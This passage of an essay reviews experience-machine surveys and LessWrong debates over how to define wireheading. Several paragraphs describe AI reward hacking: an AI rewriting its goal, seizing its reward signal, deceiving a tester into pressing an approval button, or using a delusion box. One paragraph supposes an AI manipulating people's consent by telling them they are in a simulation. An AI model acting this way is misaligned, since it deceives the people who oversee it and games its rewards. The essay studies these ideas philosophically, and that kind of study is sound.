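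Status quo bias need not account for the whole majority against the machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers reports giving Nozick's original question to 79 first-year students, 66 of whom (84%) chose reality. In De Brigard's version without details, 54% did. If the bias pushed both groups equally hard in opposite directions, about 69% would choose reality without it. This estimate is rough because the students and the descriptions differed, but it shows that most people could prefer reality even if the bias is strong.

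### Distrust, duty and the fear of dying

People also refuse for reasons Nozick asked them to ignore. When Weijers asked his students to explain their answers, 34% of those who refused had rejected some part of the story, such as the assumption that the machine would work properly. Another 9% thought that coming out every two years would be depressing, and 10% found the machine scary or unnatural. Weijers counted this last group as overreacting, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out.

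The 34% figure overstates how much distrust of the machine explains. It corresponds to about 22 of the 66 students who refused, and without them, 44 of the remaining 57 (77%) refused.

Philosophers are no better at following the instructions. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2019) found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misread or resisted the story, compared with 39% of other people. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son". This is an admirable reason to stay, but it does not show that contact with reality makes the philosopher's own life go better. Even a hedonistic utilitarian might refuse out of duty, because she could create more happiness by staying outside and persuading two other people to enter.

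Under a friendly AI, nobody outside the machine would need a user's help, and she might have good reason to trust the equipment. People who refuse today because of their children or a fear of power cuts might therefore answer differently in the world the LessWrong writers were discussing.

Some philosophers suspect that entering the machine would amount to dying. Christopher Belshaw pointed out that an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to rival Proust and climb mountains with ease would find this odd. To convince her, the machine would have to alter her memories so thoroughly that she might no longer be the same person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this objection as another failure to accept the thought experiment's premise, which is that the same person survives. But stipulating that she survives doesn't answer Belshaw's question of whether a machine could convince her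 and also preserve her identity.

### Choosing for Boris

Weijers tried to remove as many of these distractions as he could. In his version, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. Boris must choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris, ignoring everyone else. Of 77 students, 55% picked the machine for Boris, although only 16% of those who answered Nozick's question had picked it for themselves.

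In a 2018 talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers broke down what he reported as a 40-percentage-point gap between the two versions. He attributed 16 points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to splitting Boris's past evenly between the machine and reality. He had argued in an earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that status quo bias was the best explanation of the usual refusal, but his 2018 figures suggest it is one of several.

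Choosing for a stranger was also meant to reduce the bias, since people should be more detached about someone else's life. But a student knows what her own friends and plans mean to her and knows nothing about Boris's, so she can weigh little besides his pleasure. Löhr found that some people who refused the machine themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it for good. They may have been biased about themselves, or given the stranger's unknown attachments too little weight.

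Boris's real life has also been unusually bad. Nozick's readers compare the machine with their own mostly tolerable lives, whereas Boris would return to the place where he had nearly all his worst experiences. If people care about reality and also care a lot about pleasure, one would expect a majority to favor the machine.

Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy. He recruited 81 people online and told them that Boris would be just as happy in reality as in the machine, and that his best experiences so far had been divided evenly between the two. This time 73 (90%) said that Boris should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or believed, against the instructions, that life in the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

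Critics object that Rowland gave people no option to say the choice made no difference, which is what a convinced hedonist would say. But he asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said the two lives were equally good. Most wrote that reality mattered in itself.

A more serious objection, which Weijers calls the freebie problem, is that Rowland's participants gave up nothing by choosing reality. Suppose a man is 95% sure that only pleasure matters, but thinks there is a 5% chance that living in reality would add 10 points to the value of a life. If each life contains 100 points of pleasure, the real one has an expected value of 100.5, so he should choose it. If the machine offered 101 points, he should choose the machine. Rowland's result is strong evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it can't show how much.

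### A machine with other people in it

Reluctance to change one's life may not be a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith argued in 2011 that people who left De Brigard's machine would have to make new friends and get used to a new place, and that it is reasonable to want to keep the old ones. In his own survey, which covered two countries and was not limited to students, 71% stayed in the machine when leaving it meant starting again. A father who refused to exchange his daughter for a slightly more cheerful child would not be making a mistake either. Unlike the daughter, though, the friends in De Brigard's machine do not exist. People who stay for their sake must either value the experience of friendship or be unable to let go of an attachment they now know to be false.

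Weijers set out to measure how much relationships matter. He told 140 American adults that they could have a permanent place in a single-person machine, where they would meet enhanced versions of their favourite people but nobody real. Of these, 42% thought they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, so the participants would never see them again even if they declined, and 68% accepted.

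Weijers concluded that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, because the share of people who chose to stay in it fell from 58% to 32%. But these percentages measure how many people stayed, not how much they valued reality. Everyone in the second group might have cared about reality just as much but had less reason to stay. Weijers also found that people with more supportive relationships were slightly more likely to enter the machine once their friends had gone. They may have wanted at least the experience of company, but he tested many traits, so this result could easily be due to chance.

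In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) imagined that everyone else on Earth had vanished. He expected people to prefer a machine with simulated friends to a real but empty world, and concluded that Nozick had overrated reality. He did not survey anyone about this case. Even if his prediction is correct, the empty world lacks most of what people want from reality, so preferring the machine to it shows little about how they would choose now.

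In all of these cases the person in the machine is alone. In the comments on Anja's 2012 post, the LessWrong member Ghatanathoah suggested a machine that friends and relatives could enter together. Ghatanathoah thought that Nozick's machine repels people mainly because they want to fall in love with real people and make a difference to those people's lives, and that far more would enter a shared machine. Ghatanathoah expected most people to accept if they could also have children there, learn real science and history, remember their lives accurately and enter contests they might lose.

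Imagining a shared machine helps to separate the reasons for refusing Nozick's. Suppose a teacher turns down Nozick's machine but would enter a shared one with her husband and friends, as long as she knew what it was and could leave. She evidently does not mind simulated surroundings. If she would refuse once the exit was locked, she objects to confinement. If she would refuse because the machine would erase her memory of entering, she objects to the deception. Someone who refuses even when she would know what the machine was and could leave may value the physical world for itself, or may still distrust the machine.

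Even if most people accepted the shared machine, that would not vindicate hedonism. The teacher might enter only because the friends inside are conscious, but a hedonist choosing for her own good has no reason to care about that as long as they seem conscious. The use of real virtual worlds does not vindicate hedonism either. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) cites Second Life, an online world whose users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. But they meet other people there and can log off, so their behaviour is better evidence about Ghatanathoah's machine than about Nozick's.

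### Can an unstable answer support either side?

Across these surveys, the share of people choosing the machine ranges from 10% to 87%. Much of this variation is reasonable, because people should be more willing to enter when the alternative is prison or when their friends have gone. The answers are unstable only where they change with things that seem irrelevant, such as whether a person starts inside or outside the machine. Even that may be relevant if Smith is right about attachments.

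Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, reject two steps of the argument from refusals. They deny that the vast majority of people prefer reality once the scenario's wording is cleaned up, and that the value of reality best explains the preference when people do have it. They are right that nobody should now call the experience machine a conclusive argument. But step 2 above requires only that most people refuse, and 58% did so in Weijers's own cleaned-up version.

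The results don't support hedonism either. Nearly half of the students chose the less pleasant life for Boris when asked only what was good for him, and a hedonist must say they were all wrong. Weijers concluded that his least biased version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters. With Rowland's survey included, the evidence counts somewhat against hedonism, since habit and distrust cannot easily explain why 90% preferred reality when the pleasure was equal. It is still unclear how much pleasure people would give up for reality, and the amount probably varies widely from person to person.

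Framing also has practical consequences for a friendly AI. An AI that needed a majority's consent might get it by telling people that they were already in a simulation, or by moving their friends in first. To learn what people really preferred, it would have to ask the question in several ways and act only on answers that stayed the same, but present evidence suggests that many people's answers would change.

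### A wire is a different offer

Weijers told people that in the machine they would seem to strive for goals and would sometimes feel grief. An electrode that gives only pleasure would provide neither experience, so the students who chose the machine for Boris did not thereby show support for orgasmium.

Refusing the experience machine also doesn't imply that someone would refuse wireheading. A person who rejects the machine because it would give her false beliefs can't object to wireheading for that reason, since it need not deceive her. Muehlhauser's pleasure machine was closer to wireheading, and most of the people he asked refused it, but he asked them in informal conversations.

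The closest thing to a survey about wireheading is a 2018 experiment in which Hindriks and Douven asked people to imagine taking a daily pill that would make their experiences almost exclusively pleasurable for the rest of their lives, without harming their health. The pill was accepted by 53%, compared with 29% for the experience machine. Buscicchi thinks the two can't be compared, because someone who takes the pill still sees the world as it is and gives up only the ability to have feelings that suit the occasion.

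That makes the pill a poor test of whether people value reality, but a better guide to what they think of engineered pleasure. The pill could work like Pearce's higher set point. Hindriks and Douven did not say whether someone on it would still be happier at a wedding than at a funeral, or would want to get out of bed. If they had described a person lying motionless and blissful, fewer people might have accepted the pill.

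The pill and the machine offered roughly the same pleasure, yet nearly twice as many people wanted the pill. Some may have chosen it only because pills are more familiar than tanks. The rest must care about something besides how much pleasure they get, and wireheading would take away far more of this other thing than the pill does.

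## When is pleasure counterfeit?

Anja posted *A definition of wireheading* on 27 November 2012 because the subject kept coming up on LessWrong and nobody seemed to use the word consistently. Anja wondered how much of the dispute was only about words, like the argument over whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it.

Anja's post starts from four examples: a rat with an electrode, a person on heroin or soma (the harmless happiness drug in *Brave New World*), Nozick's experience machine, and an AI that rewrites its goal to always get the top score. Anja thought all four produce "counterfeit utility", which may be worthless when judged by some truer set of goals.

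### A gap between the goal and its measure

Anja defines an agent as anything that predicts the results of its possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. Calculating an outcome's true utility, or exactly how well it serves the agent's goals, would take too much computing power, so the agent scores outcomes with a substitute that usually rises and falls with true utility. An agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a gap between its true utility, measured against reality, and its substitute utility, measured against its model of reality. It wireheads itself if it deliberately creates or looks for such gaps.

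Suppose a woman wants to be healthy and judges her progress by the steps her watch counts. When she walks 10,000 steps, her health improves along with the count. If she straps the watch to her dog and is satisfied with the total, the count still reaches 10,000 but her health doesn't improve, so by Anja's definition she is wireheading herself. If the watch simply overcounts and she goes on walking as before, she isn't wireheading, because she isn't exploiting the error.

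Anja suggested that people have several layers of substitutes. Stimulation of the pleasure centre stands in for genetic fitness, and brain chemicals stand in for happiness. Anja thought most people dislike the experience machine because they have some sense of when a substitute has stopped working. Ordinary self-deception might even be a weak form of wireheading, as when a man blames every failure on his colleagues and so thinks better of his work without improving it.

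### Six test cases

The definition compares a measure with a goal, so its verdict depends on the goal. This table applies it to six cases, under three assumptions about what a person truly wants:

| | Leaving descendants | Feeling good | Pleasure, but also friends, work and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode that gives pleasure | Wireheading | Not wireheading | Wireheading if it crowds out the rest |
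| Soma | Wireheading | Not wireheading | Wireheading if it replaces solving problems |
| Enjoyable fiction | Often wireheading | Not wireheading | Usually not |
| Contraception | Usually wireheading | Not wireheading | Not wireheading |
| Relief of chronic pain | Usually not | Not wireheading | Not wireheading |
| Raised set point | Unclear | Not wireheading | Unclear |

If pleasure is counterfeit whenever it doesn't serve genetic fitness, nearly everyone is a wirehead. A commenter called brazil84 listed diet soda, junk food and birth control as examples, then asked why he wasn't spending all his money on surrogate mothers to bear his children. Anja replied that these choices would make him a wirehead only if he considered genetic fitness his true goal, which hardly anyone does.

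The computer scientist Yampolskiy accepted a very loose definition of wireheading in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*. He counted caffeine, painkillers and birth control as wireheading, and described books, films and television as "delusion boxes". Calling something wireheading in this sense isn't much of an objection to it, because the term covers both reading a paperback and turning the universe into orgasmium.

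The third column is closer to what most opponents of wireheading had in mind. Anja's definition clearly covers an electrode that makes its user lose interest in everything else she values. Ghatanathoah, who defended the definition in the comments, thought a depressed person who used a wire to lift her mood and otherwise lived normally would not be wireheading.

Soma is harder to judge. *Wirehead Hedonism* describes it as a cure-all that props up a static, loveless society without intellectual progress. A citizen who takes a tablet whenever he feels discontented is wireheading, because his discontent is a sign that something in his life is wrong and the tablet removes only the discontent. But if he takes one tablet after a bad day, it is unclear whether he is exploiting the gap "systematically".

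A reader who cries over a character in a novel knows that nobody has died. If she values stories for themselves, she is getting what she wants. The definition would count her reading as wireheading only if she wanted real friends and used novels to feel as if she had them. Contraception is a simpler case, since a couple who want sex without a baby get what they want.

The definition works best for chronic pain. Pain normally measures damage to the body, so a man who numbs a fresh fracture so he can keep running on it is exploiting a gap between the pain he feels and the damage he is doing. Pain that continues after the injury has healed no longer measures damage, and relieving it makes the measure more accurate.

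The definition leaves open whether a raised set point counts as wireheading. For the violinist with 80 extra points, the answer depends on which substitute measure she uses to judge her life, and she may use both of the likely ones. If she goes by how much her mood rises and falls, she can still tell a quarrel from a reconciliation, but if she goes by how good she feels overall, her answer will be 80 points too high.

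### If the true goal is pleasure

Anja's definition of wireheading excludes people who want only pleasure. One commenter asked Anja whether he would stop being a wirehead if he had electrodes implanted and signed a statement that they served his true utility function. Another pointed out that some people may be largely hedonists, and that for them an electrode wouldn't exploit any gap between what they feel and what they value. brazil84 thought any reasonable definition must include a person who has her brain stimulated to feel good and then does feel good. Ghatanathoah accepted that Anja's definition leaves her out if pleasure is all she wants.

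The definition doesn't settle the debate, because whether constant bliss counts as wireheading depends on whether people's true goal is pleasure, which is what the two sides disagreed about. denisbider could accept the definition and still say that his AI wouldn't wirehead anybody.

A later definition has the same difficulty. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading* describes an agent with a counter in its head that shows how satisfied it is. The agent is wireheaded if something turns up the counter directly when the agent's goals have not been achieved. By this definition, someone whose only goal is to feel satisfied would not be wireheaded, because turning up the counter achieves that goal.

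Under Anja's definition, a woman who wants only pleasure can still be wireheaded. This happens if an electrode makes her desperate for more current without giving her pleasure, because her eagerness is then a false measure of her enjoyment.

One reader doubted that humans have utility functions at all. Anja answered that people needn't know theirs exactly, because they can recognize from an "icky feeling" that they are acting against their goals. But muflax had no such feeling about wireheading, and denisbider thought the feeling was outdated. Anja added, jokingly, that one could give a score of 1 to whatever a person actually brings about and 0 to everything else. That would make wireheading impossible, since everybody would get a perfect score whatever they did.

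Ghatanathoah's best defence of the definition was a story much like the mother's choice between her son's life and the forged letters. Stan loves his family but wrongly believes he wants them safe only because it makes him happy. A mad scientist offers either to kill them and brainwash him into thinking they are alive, or to make them rich and brainwash him into thinking they are dead. Because of his false belief, Stan picks the first option and sacrifices his family, whom he cares about most.

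The story shows how wireheading could be a mistake by a person's own standards, regardless of evolutionary fitness or other people's preferences. But it works because we are told what Stan truly wants. A man who cared only about his own happiness would make the same choice, so we couldn't infer what Stan wants from his choice alone.

Ghatanathoah also described a man who loves sweets but believes that the only reason to eat is nutrition, so he makes himself eat health food he hates. He too has mistaken one part of what he wants for the whole. Ghatanathoah thought this man counted as wireheaded, which would mean that wireheading doesn't require pleasure.

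### One part of a mind against another

Yudkowsky replied to Anja that the human and AI cases are quite different. When a human wireheads, one part of her personality, usually one that values simple pleasure, gets what it wants at the expense of other parts that have desires about the outside world. An AI that seizes control of its reward has no such internal conflict. It does exactly what its programmers built it to do, and counts as wireheaded only because they intended something else.

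This improves on Anja's definition in one respect, because it judges a human wirehead by the person's own standards. An addict who hates herself for stealing from her brother to buy heroin already knows that something has gone wrong. Ghatanathoah made a similar point with two terms from psychiatry: ego-syntonic desires, which fit a person's picture of herself, and ego-dystonic desires, which feel alien to her. Ghatanathoah thought the ego-syntonic desires came closest to a person's true utility function, but admitted that people sometimes adopt foolish ideals. For example, a student who decides to live on four hours' sleep may be better off if he can't do it.

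Yudkowsky's account also doesn't cover the people who were argued about most fiercely in the 2010 debate. Someone who wholeheartedly wants bliss has no part that loses out when she gets it. The same is true of someone whose desires have all been rewritten by an AI, since no part of her still objects. To argue that the AI wronged her, one has to appeal to what she wanted before, as rwallace did when he demanded consent.

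The contrast with AI may be less sharp than Yudkowsky made it. *Superintelligence and wireheading* argues that even an AI with goals about the real world may wirehead if some parts of its program become far more capable than the whole. Such an AI would be in conflict with itself, somewhat as an addict is.

### Forged money and false perceptions

In *The Wirehead Problem*, an essay on machine intelligence, Tyler compared wireheads to counterfeiters. Society uses money to reward useful work, and counterfeiters take the reward without doing the work. Similarly, a drug addict gets the pleasure that normally comes from food and sex, but without eating or having sex.

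The comparison with counterfeit money explains why a society might disapprove of wireheads, but it matters much less for life under a friendly AI. Yampolskiy observes that people who go straight for the reward contribute nothing, so others object to supporting them while resources are scarce. If machines could supply practically unlimited wealth, blissful humans would no longer be a burden. Pleasure also differs from money because a woman can know all about her electrode and feel just as wonderful, while a forged note loses its value once shopkeepers recognize it.

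In a comment on Anja's post, Tyler proposed calling the whole category "utility counterfeiting". He wanted to keep "wireheading" for getting reward directly, and to call the manipulation of one's own perceptions, which includes Nozick's experience machine, "the pornography problem". Anja liked "utility counterfeiting" but suggested replacing "the pornography problem" with "self-delusion". Tyler answered that people can enjoy pornography without believing anything false. Ghatanathoah denied that pornography was counterfeit at all, because people also value sexual pleasure and looking at naked bodies for their own sake.

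In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) defended the broader use of "wireheading". A delusion box is an imaginary device that distorts what a machine perceives. Hibbard argued that when a machine that learns from rewards uses a delusion box to increase the reward it observes, it does precisely what the rat does by pressing its lever.

Tyler's distinction is worth keeping for humans, because an experience machine deceives its user and an electrode need not. A commenter on *Why no wireheading* overlooked this difference. He rejected wireheading because some of its pleasures would be "a lie, a delusion", but he imagined a device that made him delight in knowledge, beauty and charisma he didn't have. That is a good objection to giving people the joy of discovery without a discovery, as denisbider was willing to do. It doesn't apply to plain bliss,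 which isn't about anything and so can't be false.

### Pain that signals nothing

Pearce found the term "utility counterfeiting" memorable but worried that it prejudged the question. He pointed to neuropathic pain, which comes from damaged nerves and doesn't warn the sufferer of anything. That doesn't make the pain any less bad, and nobody would call it counterfeit. He asked why bliss that signals nothing should be any less good or authentic.

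Pearce's argument convincingly answers anyone who thinks that unearned pleasure isn't real pleasure. A man who feels pain in a missing foot is really in pain, and the joy from Stock's pill is just as real. But the discovery is counterfeit, and Yudkowsky wanted a real discovery as well as the joy. Pearce's argument doesn't show that the pill provides one.

Pearce then made the same accusation against evolution, which he wrote has worked by creating ever more sophisticated counterfeits. Wealth, status and attractive partners seem valuable in themselves because wanting them helped our ancestors' genes to spread. A mechanistic explanation of why we value our friends might be that they trigger the release of opioids in our brains, though we like to think we value them for who they are. This is unsettling but less convincing. Opioids may have taught a woman to love her friend, as stickers taught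 the girl to love books, but they needn't be what she loves. She could test this by asking whether she would trade her friend for an injection of opioids.

### Who decides what the goal is?

Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, argued that wireheading is not a natural category and that behaviour is wireheading only relative to some goal. He imagined an AI that gets its reward when a human tester presses a button to approve of its behaviour, and that tricks the tester into pressing it. This seems to be wireheading, unless the tester is a meddlesome government inspector and the AI's makers want the button pressed only so that he will go away. In that case, the same software, behaving in the same way, is doing what its makers want.

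Whether the woman who straps her watch to the dog is fooling herself also depends on what she wants. She is if she wants to be healthy, but if she wants only the bonus her employer pays for steps, she is being efficient, though dishonest.

A commenter applied this to heroin, arguing that injecting feels to the addict like getting what he wants, and looks like wireheading only to someone who judges him by other goals. Armstrong mostly agreed, but pointed out that at other moments addicts prefer not to take the drug. He said he had a milder addiction to news, and had done things that he knew before, during and after he didn't want to do.

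His reply limits how far the argument goes. If an addict can judge for himself whether he is wireheading, the verdict can depend on goals without depending on other people's opinions. Many addicts are wireheads by their own standards. But if someone has considered the alternatives and still wants bliss above everything, calling him a wirehead expresses only other people's disagreement.

People may also be unsure what their own goals are. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, a LessWrong post, suggests that people learn about their goals from pleasure and disgust, much as they learn about the world from what they see. In its example, a person enjoys a dish called escamoles, then finds out that it is made of ant larvae. He feels disgusted, but he knows he recoils from all insects automatically, so he partly discounts the disgust as evidence of what he values.

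On this view, pleasure is misleading when something other than a person's values produces it. Stimulation from an electrode would feel wonderful whatever the user cared about, so she shouldn't take the feeling as a sign that her life is going well by her own standards. A hedonist would agree but wouldn't mind, because she values pleasure for its own sake rather than as a sign of how her life is going.

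One commenter doubted that people could always tell which feelings to discount. A man who loves singing, for example, might find it meaningless while he is ill. He could conclude that the illness hid his love of singing or that he loves singing only when he is healthy, and his feelings fit both conclusions equally. The commenter thought people's feelings about the experience machine were ambiguous in the same way, and expected that even after as much reflection as possible, some people would wirehead and others would not.
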